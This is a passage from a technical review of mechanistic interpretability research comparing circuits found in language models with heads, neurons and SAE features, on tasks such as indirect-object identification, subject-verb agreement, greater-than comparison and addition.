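Researchers can also measure mediation for each step of a proposed algorithm. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, used path patching to do this for the indirect-object task in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. To score the step from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, they ablated the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers and divided the effect by that of ablating the input from all earlier heads. If the first ablation lowers the logit difference by 2.0 and the second by 2.5, the step scores 80%.

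Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. The step scores nevertheless stayed fairly constant once the circuit had formed, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write directly to the output. Comparing head lists from two checkpoints could therefore suggest that the mechanism had changed even though its steps had stayed the same.

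Tigges and colleagues chose the heads at each checkpoint partly by testing whether they behaved like name movers, S-inhibition heads and so on, so finding heads in these roles throughout is not surprising. The scores are stronger evidence because they could have fallen. But with a score of 60%, another process could account for the rest of the behavior, and that process could have changed without affecting the score much.

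Models of different sizes also used broadly similar algorithms, but there were exceptions. The circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads. The heads that suppress repeated names helped the Pythia models by lowering the wrong name's score, whereas in GPT-2 small they lower the right name's score. These results come from one model family and a simple task. Tigges and colleagues think that algorithms may be less stable on harder tasks, which can be solved in more ways.

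Interventions can also test whether circuits at different granularities describe the same algorithm. A head circuit and a feature circuit can both imply that information about the repeated name reaches the last position before the model selects the other name. If interventions on heads and on features both confirm these steps and their order, the two circuits agree on the algorithm, even if individual heads and features don't correspond.

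### Running a circuit under another condition

A transfer test takes a circuit found on one set of prompts and runs it alone on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did this between variants of the same task in three models, and circuits often failed on another variant. If variant A's circuit works on variant B but B's fails on A, A's mechanism may include B's, or the two may be different but overlap. Failure in both directions is stronger evidence of two mechanisms. It occurred between some variants of the indirect-object task in all three models, but never between variants of arithmetic.

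Bayat Makou and colleagues provide the most detailed test of whether different-looking circuits compute different things. In their copying task, each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, so the correct next word was the target. The words in each prompt all came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to very common in the training data, or from a control that sampled words in proportion to their frequency.

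The ACDC algorithm goes through the connections between heads and MLP blocks and removes each one that changes the output by less than a threshold when patched. Running it on five conditions, with three sets of prompts for each, in five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters produced 75 circuits.

To test whether the differences mattered, they started from a strict core of connections that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the connections found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the other four.

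| Pythia model | Jaccard index between conditions | Share of circuit accuracy kept by the strict core | Gain on the connections' own condition (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.76 | 71% | 12 | 10 |
| 160M | 0.56 | 67% | 30 | 28 |
| 410M | 0.43 | 53% | 45 | 43 |
| 1B | 0.47 | 45% | 51 | 49 |
| 1.4B | 0.37 | 14% | 76 | 73 |

The condition-specific connections improved performance on other conditions almost as much as on their own, whereas the same number of random connections added only 1 to 3 points. They were also unstable, with only 1% to 2% reappearing in all three runs for their condition. The strict core performed poorly in the larger models, but it excluded any connection that even one condition had missed. A looser core, containing every connection found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance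 in the four models above 70M parameters.

The small advantage on a circuit's own condition is statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues think it comes from their ablation method rather than from weak specialisation, because it disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. That result is only moderately convincing for the larger models, whose accuracy was then close to chance. Their interchange interventions, which do not use the circuits, support the same conclusion. They moved the residual stream at the last position from one prompt to another, and in the four larger models the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time. Whether the two prompts came from the same band changed this by at most 0.4 percentage points.

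Transfer accuracy depended on direction. In the 1.4B model, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the common-word connections, which may explain the difference. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, connections again transferred well, but the asymmetry was mostly reversed.

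### Whether the transfer test can detect a real difference

To check whether their test could distinguish different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens. One cue meant that the model should copy from the prompt, as before. The other meant that it should ignore the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite.

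The same circuit search then gave clear results in all six models. Circuits from repeated runs on one rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, compared with the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. When circuits were run on the other rule's prompts, they chose the right answer over the answer their own rule would give 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The connections specific to one rule did not improve performance on the other.

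This control makes the negative result for word frequency more credible, but it is an easy case because one rule relied on attention and the other on MLP blocks. It doesn't show that the method would separate two mechanisms that use the same heads. ACDC also keeps or removes a connection at all token positions together, so the transfer test might miss a case where two conditions use the same connection at different positions. The study also didn't look at features inside the components, which leaves open whether feature circuits vary in the same harmless way.

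### Keeping whole units or only selected connections

A transfer test's result also depends on which connections the researcher preserves. Suppose head A is in a circuit only because of its connection to head B. An edge-level test preserves the signal from A to B and corrupts everything else A sends. A source-level test preserves all of A's outgoing connections, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies use source-level tests or something close to them.

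For the strict core, accuracy was 22 percentage points higher at source level in the 70M model and 85 points higher in the 1.4B model, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. A source-level test would therefore have made the strict core look like a nearly complete account of the 1.4B model's copying, even though the selected connections alone rarely gave the right answer.

Source-level tests can test whether certain heads suffice, but not whether certain connections between them do. This matters when researchers compare heads with features, because a head analysis often keeps whole heads, while a feature analysis may keep only selected connections between features. If the heads reach 95% faithfulness and the features 60%, the stricter test applied to the features may explain the entire gap.

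### How many circuits pass the same tests

In very small networks, researchers can count every explanation that passes a given test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subgraph as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron in these circuits a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit.

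They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. They tested one algorithm that combines "A or B" with "not both", and another that combines "A but not B" with "B but not A". Both passed interchange interventions perfectly in the same network, with a total of 159 successful ways to place their intermediate values on neurons.

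When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one interpretation. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the problem for language models in some respects. XOR has only four input combinations, so it is easy to satisfy, and a working circuit with one superfluous connection counts as a separate circuit. The researchers also tested only whether a circuit worked alone, not what happened when they removed it from the network. Training one network on several logic gates at once lowered the number of explanations, up to four gates, and language models learn far more than four tasks. But Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone who expects the problem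 to disappear in larger models has to show why. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) provides some direct evidence from language models, proving that one task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with a model's size that different sets of connections inevitably add up to nearly the same output. The proof does not show that a given search will find these circuits.

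Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 chosen neurons on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). Patching in the neurons' activations from a question about the main character made three small models prefer the intermediate answer, here "Simba", on most such questions. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 neurons changed the model's preference, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Two researchers could therefore publish circuits with a Jaccard index of 0, each supported by a successful intervention.

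Such alternatives existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original logit difference was below 4, but in 4 of the 13 cases where it was above 4. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation. It makes sense, though, because a small logit difference means the model only slightly favors the right answer, and a small change can reverse that.

### What "the same circuit" can mean

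Given these results, "the same circuit" is too vague for a claim about convergence. Two head circuits are strictly the same if they have the same heads and connections, but this test can't apply to a head circuit and a feature circuit, because their components are different. Calling those two the same might mean that they succeed and fail on the same prompts, that the effect of one passes through the other, or that both compute the same intermediate values in the same order.

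One of these claims can be true when another is false. The two XOR algorithms agree on every input but have different intermediate values. The Pythia models kept the same steps while heads changed roles. A report should therefore state the relation it tested, for example "ablating these heads lowers these features, and restoring the features brings back 83% of the effect".

### How to read a disagreement

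Two circuits may differ because they reflect different mechanisms, because they are equivalent circuits for one mechanism, or because a method failed to find a good circuit. If the circuits come from different sets of prompts, running each circuit on both sets distinguishes most of these cases.

| Result on its own prompts | Result on the other circuit's prompts | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
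| Both work | Both work | Equivalent circuits |
| Both work | Both fail | Different mechanisms |
| Both work | Only one works | One mechanism includes the other, or they partly overlap |
| One fails | Not informative | Weak method |

Before treating low overlap between circuits as evidence of a second mechanism, researchers should rule out a weak search method as the cause. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search with EAP-IG, the new circuits had Jaccard indices of only 0.28 to 0.60 with the original ones. But at the same size, the EAP-IG circuits for the 1.4B model had 2% accuracy on their own condition, compared with 88% for ACDC, and they needed about five times as many connections to reach 60%. The low overlap at equal size therefore reflects EAP-IG's performance on this task more than it reflects the model.

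A head circuit and a feature circuit are often found using the same prompts, so there is no second set of prompts to swap. The researcher can instead test both circuits on new kinds of sentences. For instance, if both rely on the "and" between two names, both should perform worse when "alongside" replaces it. If only the feature circuit performs worse, the heads probably also use some other signal.

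When two circuits are equivalent, the model may have two working routes, or the searches may have kept different parts of one. Bayat Makou and colleagues could not tell which was true of their circuits and suggest that finding out would take targeted ablations of several circuits. A researcher could remove from the full model only the units that the two circuits do not share, first one circuit's, then the other's, then both sets together. If each set can be removed alone with little damage but removing both destroys the behaviour, the model has two routes and either is enough. If the behaviour survives the removal of both sets, and no backup has taken over, the model didn't need the units that differed between the circuits.

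## Subject-verb agreement in features, neurons and heads

In English, a verb agrees with its subject even when another noun is closer to it. "The secretaries near the car" takes "are", although "car" is singular. A language model has to register that "secretaries" is plural and use that information several words later. Researchers have traced how models do this in features, in neurons, and in neurons together with an attention head. But they studied different models and did not all test their circuits the same way.

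### Feature circuits in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues used four kinds of sentence. Each prompt has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

| Variant | Prompt | Right and wrong verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
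| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

On average over the four variants, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's preference for the right verb on new sentences, and ablating only a few nodes removed the preference. When Marks and colleagues repeated the search with neurons, they needed about 1,500 to explain half of the performance and hundreds to remove it. They ablated only units in layer 2 and later, because earlier units tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different ones.

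The roles come from a single, smaller circuit for agreement across a relative clause. Marks and colleagues raised the cut-off until 86 nodes remained, to keep the labelling manageable. Some of these features respond to the subject's number (singular or plural), some mark the start of a phrase that modifies the subject, and others promote singular or plural verb forms. In one pathway, features of the embeddings and MLP outputs detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs in general. A second pathway starts the same way but uses the phrase-start features to move the number to the end of the relative clause. This circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the labelled roles account for about a fifth of the model's preference.

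Marks and colleagues also compared the circuits for different variants of the task. The circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase overlapped considerably with each other and less with the circuits for the other two variants. This makes sense, because these are the only two variants in which a modifying phrase separates the subject from its verb.

### Why the neuron circuits were so large

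The 1,500 neurons were coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, not hidden coordinates of the MLP blocks. This choice can make a simple mechanism look spread out. Suppose only one hidden neuron $k$ changes when "secretary" becomes "secretaries". The block's output then changes by $\Delta n_k\, w_k$, and the neuron's attribution score is

$$s(n_k) = \Delta n_k\,(w_k \cdot g) = \sum_c \Delta n_k\, w_{k,c}\, g_c$$

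where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the block's output. Each term of the sum is the score of one output coordinate $c$. Pythia-70M has 512 of these coordinates. If they all contributed equally, a circuit of output coordinates would need 256 units to keep half of an effect that comes from one hidden neuron. Real contributions are unequal and some are negative, so the count would be different, but one neuron's effect will normally spread over many coordinates.

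The feature circuits also had an advantage, because each error term counts as one node although it is a vector of 512 numbers. Three error terms contain 1,536 numbers, about as many as the 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues point out that error terms and neurons can't be fairly compared, and also tested feature circuits without error terms. Removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

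Arora and colleagues tested how much the choice of neuron matters, using the same four variants in Llama 3.1 8B. They found circuits on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. With integrated gradients, the kind of score Marks and colleagues had used, circuits of hidden neurons were about a hundredth the size of circuits of MLP output coordinates, even though the model has 3.5 times as many hidden neurons as output coordinates (14,336 against 4,096 in each layer).

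The hidden-neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE feature circuits. That gap closed when Arora and colleagues scored the units with RelP, which improved the neuron circuits much more than the feature circuits. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. In Llama, therefore, most of the apparent advantage of features came from where researchers measured the neurons, and the rest from how they scored them.

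The same is probably true of Pythia-70M, but Arora and colleagues did not test it. They got similar results in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where the size of the SAE made little difference. Unlike the Pythia models, the Llama and Gemma models have gated MLP blocks, which Arora and colleagues suggest may favour sparse neuron circuits. The result also does not show whether neurons are as easy to understand as features. The crowdworkers who preferred features were comparing them with neurons in the broader sense used by Marks and colleagues, so their ratings provide little evidence about hidden neurons.

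### What the Llama neurons respond to

Arora and colleagues examined a 500-neuron circuit for prompts such as "The secretaries near the cars". At "secretaries" and "near", the highest-scoring neurons are mostly in the middle layers and encode whether the noun is singular or plural. At "cars", where the model predicts the verb, they are mostly in late layers and encode the same for the verb. Neuron 4,140 of layer 17 scores highly at "secretaries" and "near" and fires on plural nouns. Neuron 10,537 of layer 29 scores highly at "cars" and fires before forms of "be". Both neurons fire this way in several languages.

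These descriptions come from the researchers' reading of the texts that activate each neuron. The automatic labels are less helpful. One label for neuron 12,056 of layer 19, which the researchers link to plural subjects, is "direct references to objects or concepts". The label for its positive activations includes the token "podem", which is Portuguese for "they can". Someone comparing only labels could easily miss the connection between this neuron and a feature labelled "plural subject".

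This circuit also can't explain how the number gets from "secretaries" to "cars", because it leaves out the attention heads.

### Eighteen neurons and one head in Pythia-1B

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied heads and hidden neurons together. Their main model, Pythia-1B, has 16 layers, each with 8 heads and 8,192 neurons. They searched for the circuit on 400 pairs of sentences, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", and tested it on 192 other pairs. The final circuit has 18 neurons and one head (head 7 of layer 13).

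| Position and layers | Units | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Subject, layers 1 to 12 | 10 neurons | Respond to plural nouns |
| Last position, layer 13 | Head 13.7 | Carries the number from the subject |
| Last position, layer 14 | 3 neurons | Promote the right verb form |
| Last position, layers 14 and 15 | 5 neurons | Work against the right verb form |

The ten subject neurons activate on plural nouns but hardly at all on singular ones. One of them, in layer 5, has an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on words that aren't nouns. At the last position, some neurons respond to singular subjects and others to plural ones. One neuron in layer 14 averages 1.67 after singular subjects and −0.05 after plural ones, while another averages 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones. The five opposing neurons resemble the negative name movers of the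 indirect-object circuit. When Yao and colleagues ablated all five, the model's preference for the correct verb grew by 24.7%.

They measured this preference as the log-probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, which averaged 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages lowered it to 0.76, which gives a necessity of

$$\frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\%$$

They then replaced the circuit's activations with those from the partner sentence, whose subject has the opposite number. If the circuit carried all the information about number, the preference would have moved from 3.48 to −3.48. It moved to −2.29, which gives what they call a sufficiency of

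$$\frac{3.48 + 2.29}{3.48 + 3.48} = 83\%$$

The head contributes most to these figures. It has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68% on its own, so the 18 neurons add 11 and 15 percentage points. When Yao and colleagues used the 1,024 highest-ranked neurons together with the attention heads, both measures rose to about 98%. They therefore present the small circuit as a sparse account of one route, not as the whole mechanism. Another head, 15.2, and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the information about grammatical number.

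Head 13.7 carries a very simple signal. It produces a vector of 256 numbers before its output matrix, and Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a direction in that vector along which swapping activations between sentences changes the answer. Swapping or averaging the activation along one such direction had about the same effect as doing so for the whole head (71% on both measures). Averaging the rest of the head's output slightly increased the preference for the right verb.

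The circuit also works on sentences other than those Yao and colleagues used to find it. On 80 sentences based on Wikipedia text, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%. They also left the circuit unchanged and replaced the other MLP activations in the same layers and positions with those from other sentences. The preference stayed at about 3.5 whether the other sentence's subject had the same or the opposite number. This is good evidence that the remaining neurons in those layers and positions contribute little information about number.

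### How the researchers chose the units

Yao and colleagues first tested every head at the last position. Head 13.7 reached 67%, and the next head reached 14%. They took most of the neurons from a RelP ranking and added a few by hand, choosing ones whose output pointed along the direction that DAS had found to carry grammatical number in the next layer. This gave 21 candidates, and they removed the three that mattered least.

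Yao and colleagues hand-picked the neurons for carrying number, so these neurons can't serve as independent evidence that neurons carry number. The order of the circuit is not a separate finding either. The search was mildly circular because, after locating the head, the researchers considered only neurons at the subject position before it and at the last position after it.

The RelP ranking is better evidence, since it used neither the head nor the number directions. All 18 neurons are in its top 35 and in the top 35 by integrated gradients. The two rankings share 44 of their top 50 neurons, a Jaccard index of 0.79. Yao and colleagues compared two versions of RelP that differ in whether a neuron gets credit for effects that pass through later MLP blocks. These versions share 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024, a Jaccard index of 0.21. The top neurons are thus well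 established for this task, but the membership of a thousand-neuron circuit would depend heavily on the scoring rule.

The strongest evidence linking the neurons to the head comes from a mediation test. Yao and colleagues swapped a subject neuron's activation, then repeated the swap while holding fixed what one head carried from the subject to the last position. The part of the neuron's effect on the verb that disappeared must have passed through that head. A similar test measures how much of the head's effect passes through the neurons after it. In the final model, the highest-ranked neurons on both sides worked mainly with head 13.7. They could instead have worked with head 15.2 or with head 15.7, the most important head early in training.

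The results also depend on which training checkpoint is analyzed. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, Pythia-1B already chose the right verbs for 99% of the sentence pairs, and it finished at 95%. Over the same period, the number of subject neurons needed for 50% necessity and sufficiency fell from about 555 to 31, and the leading head changed from head 15.7 to head 13.7. Many of the important neurons stayed the same, including 18 of the 21 needed at step 18,000. A head analysis at one checkpoint and a neuron analysis at another could therefore disagree even if both were correct.

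### Which claims the three studies support

The table shows how differently the three teams set up their main tests.

| | Marks and colleagues | Arora and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-70M | Llama 3.1 8B | Pythia-1B |
| Units | SAE features and error terms | Hidden MLP neurons | Hidden MLP neurons and one head |
| Reported size | Under 100 nodes for most of the performance | About 200 neurons for nearly all of it | 18 neurons and one head |
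| Main test | Ablate everything outside the circuit | Ablate everything outside the circuit | Ablate or swap the circuit itself |

All three support the claim that a small share of a model's units has a large effect on agreement. But the circuit sizes are not evidence that neurons and a head describe agreement more compactly than features do. A circuit that can change the answer while the rest of the model runs normally may fail when everything else is ablated, so the 83% is not a faithfulness score. Circuit size also varies widely between models of the same design. Yao and colleagues studied ten training runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. In the eight runs without training problems, the number of subject neurons needed for 50% necessity and sufficiency ranged from 6 to 58.

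The studies also agree on the order of the steps. Units at the subject respond to its number, and later units favour one form of the verb. This agreement is weak evidence because the setup left little room for any other result. The paired sentences differ only in the subject, and these models pass information only from earlier positions to later ones, so a unit at a position before the subject has the same activation on both sentences. The model predicts the verb at the last position, so any model that solves the task must carry the subject's number to that position.

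The preposition is more interesting, since a model could skip it and carry the number straight from the subject to the last word. Marks and colleagues found features that mark the start of a modifying phrase and help move the number along. In Llama, some of the highest-scoring neurons at "near" encode the number of the preceding noun. In Pythia-1B, head 13.7 gets number information from the preposition as well as the subject, though the preposition has about half the effect. Results from three models and two kinds of fine unit thus point to the same intermediate position. The roles match less closely, because a feature that marks the start of a phrase need not carry the number.

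The studies also partly agree on which sentences the models treat alike. Yao and colleagues took the circuit's activations from one type of sentence and inserted them into another. Activations from sentences with a prepositional phrase had a sufficiency of 72% to 85% in the other types, including relative clauses. Activations from simple sentences reached only 53% to 59% in sentences with a modifying phrase. The feature circuits likewise overlapped less between simple sentences and those with a phrase between the subject and verb. Both results may arise simply because the subject in "The parents" is also the last word, so units that normally act at two positions have to act at one.

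There is some outside support at the level of heads. Yao and colleagues cite Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), who found a single head in Gemma-2B that carries grammatical number in both English and Spanish.

### The missing comparison

None of these three papers compares a feature circuit with a neuron circuit unit by unit in the same model. Arora and colleagues came closest by finding both kinds of circuit in Llama 3.1 8B on the same sentences. They compared the two circuits on size, faithfulness and completeness, which doesn't show whether the features and neurons do the same things.

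If both circuits come from one model, high scores are some evidence that they are connected. Suppose each circuit had perfect faithfulness and completeness. The features alone would be enough to choose the right verb, but ablating the neurons would remove the model's preference for it. This is possible only if ablating the neurons disturbs those features or makes other units promote the wrong verb. The first explanation is more natural, and it would mean that both circuits are part of the same pathway.

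Even so, the circuits could divide the work differently. One "plural subject" feature might combine ten neurons, or one neuron might contribute to several features. There might also be separate features for singular and plural nouns, whereas the ten subject neurons in Pythia-1B detect only plurals. Both accounts predict "is" after "The guard" and "are" after "The guards", so a faithfulness score can't be used to decide between them. A better test would be to set the plural signal at the subject to its average on words that aren't nouns. If singular is the default, the model should then predict "is". If the model needs a separate singular signal, it should have only a weak preference between "is" and "are".

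Researchers could make the direct comparison in Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma-2-2B, which both have public SAEs. Yao and colleagues report that the published version of the study by Marks and colleagues includes feature circuits for Gemma-2-2B. After excluding features that only copy neurons, researchers could use a mediation test to measure how much of the neurons' effect passes through the remaining features. For the heads, they could train an SAE on the attention outputs and check whether a feature's slice for the main head points along the single direction that carries grammatical number.

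Sentences with an adverb would be another useful test. When Yao and colleagues added a word such as "often" before the verb, the sufficiency of their circuit fell from 83% to 42%. They suspect that the neurons at the last position work only directly after a noun phrase. If a feature circuit for Pythia-1B failed on the same sentences, that would be good evidence that the two descriptions depend on the same final step. If it still worked, the features would include a way of choosing the verb that the 18 neurons leave out.

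## Greater-than comparison and addition in heads, neurons and features

For the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, researchers have made the comparison that is missing for subject-verb agreement. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. One team traced this behaviour through heads, MLP blocks and neurons, and another analysed it with transcoder features and compared these directly with neurons. Findings on addition are harder to compare because researchers have described it in two ways that sound incompatible.

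### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 such sentences with different nouns and start years. They added up the probabilities of all two-digit numbers above the start year and subtracted those of the other two-digit numbers. This probability difference can range from −100% to 100%, and the model averaged 81.7%.

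They searched for the circuit with path patching, using corrupted sentences in which the start year ends in 01. On these sentences, a unit that normally favours numbers above 32 favours almost every number, so patching it clearly worsens performance. The circuit has seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) and the last four MLP blocks (8 to 11). The probability difference was 72.7% when only the circuit's paths received the real start year, and −36.6% when only the rest of the model received it.

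The heads attend from the last position to the start year's final digits, here "32", and copy that number into the residual stream. MLP blocks 9 and 10 then raise the logits of the numbers above it. Block 11 mainly raises the logits of roughly the next 50 years, and block 8 acts mostly through the later blocks.

Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are also induction heads in the indirect-object circuit, and 5.1 is the induction head that needs a match of at least two tokens. Induction would explain what these three heads do here, since "the year 17" has already occurred once, followed by "32". Needing a longer match may also explain why 5.1 takes part in this task but not in the indirect-object task.

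Hanna and colleagues then patched each of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 and found that most had almost no direct effect. No single neuron could do the comparison anyway. If neuron $k$ has activation $n_k(s)$ for start year $s$, its direct contribution to the logit of end year $y$ is

$$n_k(s)\,(w_k \cdot u_y)$$

where $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of $y$. The start year changes only the size of this contribution, whereas the cut-off between wrong and right answers has to move with the start year.

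Several neurons together can shift the cutoff as the start year changes. Suppose four idealised neurons have thresholds of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Each fires when the start year is below its threshold and adds 1 to the logit of every end year at or above it. With a start year of 32, the end year 85 gets 3 points, 45 gets 1, and 35 and 25 both get 0. The sum favours later years but doesn't separate 35 from 25. Adding neurons with other thresholds would make the cutoff more precise. The real neurons are less regular, but the ten most important ones also add up to a rough greater-than pattern, which becomes sharper as more neurons are added.

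### Transcoder features on the same task

Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, started with one prompt, "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", and traced the most important paths between features. The search gave high scores to features of MLP 10, which received their input from earlier features through head 9.1. MLP 10 and head 9.1 are both in the published circuit. The team already knew that circuit, but the search could have found other blocks and heads, so the result is evidence about where the computation happens.

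The two studies agree less closely on how head 9.1 connects to the MLPs. Hanna and colleagues traced it mainly into MLP 9 and directly to the output, and found that the later blocks depend heavily on the blocks before them. Dunefsky and colleagues traced it into MLP 10 and don't report the other six heads. Their shorter prompts leave out "the year", so only "17" repeats, which should make head 5.1 in particular matter less.

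Dunefsky and colleagues then used 100 prompts, one for each two-digit start year. The MLP 10 features that varied most across these prompts fire on start years in certain ranges and promote the years that follow, much like the threshold neurons above. For each of these features, they also used the weights alone to find the features in the first MLP block most strongly connected to it through head 9.1. The tokens that most activate those earlier features include two-digit numbers, which make up only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens. Since this calculation uses no prompts, its result can't be an artefact of the sentence template.

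They then compared MLP 10's features and neurons by ranking each kind by how much its activations varied, keeping the top $k$, setting the rest to zero, and measuring the probability difference. With fewer than 24 units, features did better. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it raises the logits of all the years about equally. Without that feature, a handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same. The full transcoder still performed worse than the original model.

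The comparison favours features in two ways. First, a neuron's activation can vary a lot without affecting the answer, so ranking by variation may have left out the neurons that Hanna and colleagues had found by patching. Second, after the researcher removes most features, the transcoder's learned constant can still supply part of the block's average output, whereas setting neurons to zero removes their average contribution. A fairer comparison would rank both kinds of unit by their measured effects and replace the rest with their averages.

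The relative sizes matter less to the claim about the mechanism than the roles do. The head analysis, the neurons and the features all support the same account, in which heads bring the start year to the last position and MLP units that respond to different ranges of years add up to the greater-than pattern. The transcoder was trained to imitate MLP 10, so it had to reproduce the block's overall greater-than pattern, but it did not have to do so with features that respond to ranges of years.

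### Addition as many simple rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. Patching whole components showed that a few heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks produce the answer. This component circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four arithmetic operations. From layer 16 onwards, a linear classifier could decode the answer at the last position.

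They then patched individual neurons. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough for high faithfulness on any one operation. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and promotes numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call such a pattern a heuristic and conclude that the model combines many heuristics instead of following one algorithm. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the kinds they found: ranges, remainders (such as an even first number), digit patterns, equal operands, and small sets of division results.

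An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one heuristic. It compared the prompts that most strongly activate a neuron with those that fit the heuristic, and required an overlap above 0.6. To test the labels, the researchers ablated all neurons with a given heuristic. Accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and by less on other prompts, so the labels predict which sums the ablation affects most.

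When the model answered a prompt wrongly, the matching neurons added less to the right answer's logit than they did on correctly answered prompts. A shortage of rules did not cause these mistakes, since the wrongly answered prompts had slightly more matching neurons.

### Addition as rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) began with how models represent numbers. They studied three models, among them GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and fitted the residual stream at a number $a$ with a few waves and a straight line:

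$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\big]^{\top}$$

The periods $T$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a fitted matrix. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like the hand of a clock with $T$ hours. The circle with period 10 records the last digit, and the one with period 2 records whether the number is even.

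They tested the fit by patching it into the model in place of the real activation. In GPT-J, patching in the real activation raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, and the first nine principal components, which have as many dimensions as the helix, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, which is a useful control because enough waves can fit any pattern. The principal components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so the helix doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

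To add $a$ and $b$, the model has to turn one hand of each clock by the angle of the other:

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\tfrac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\tfrac{2\pi b}{T}$$

In GPT-J, a few heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of $a$ and $b$ to the last position. MLP blocks 14 to 18 then build the helix of $a+b$, and blocks 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark support this with patches that replace the last position's activation with the helix of $a+b$. These patches show that the model uses a helical representation of the sum. They are weaker evidence that the model computes it by multiplying waves, since another calculation could produce the same representation.

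### Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connected this representation to particular neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They started with questions like "What month is six months after August?" Using distributed alignment search, as Yao and colleagues did for grammatical number, they found that the layer 18 MLP combines the two inputs at the last position, whether the question involves months, weekdays, hours or ordinary addition.

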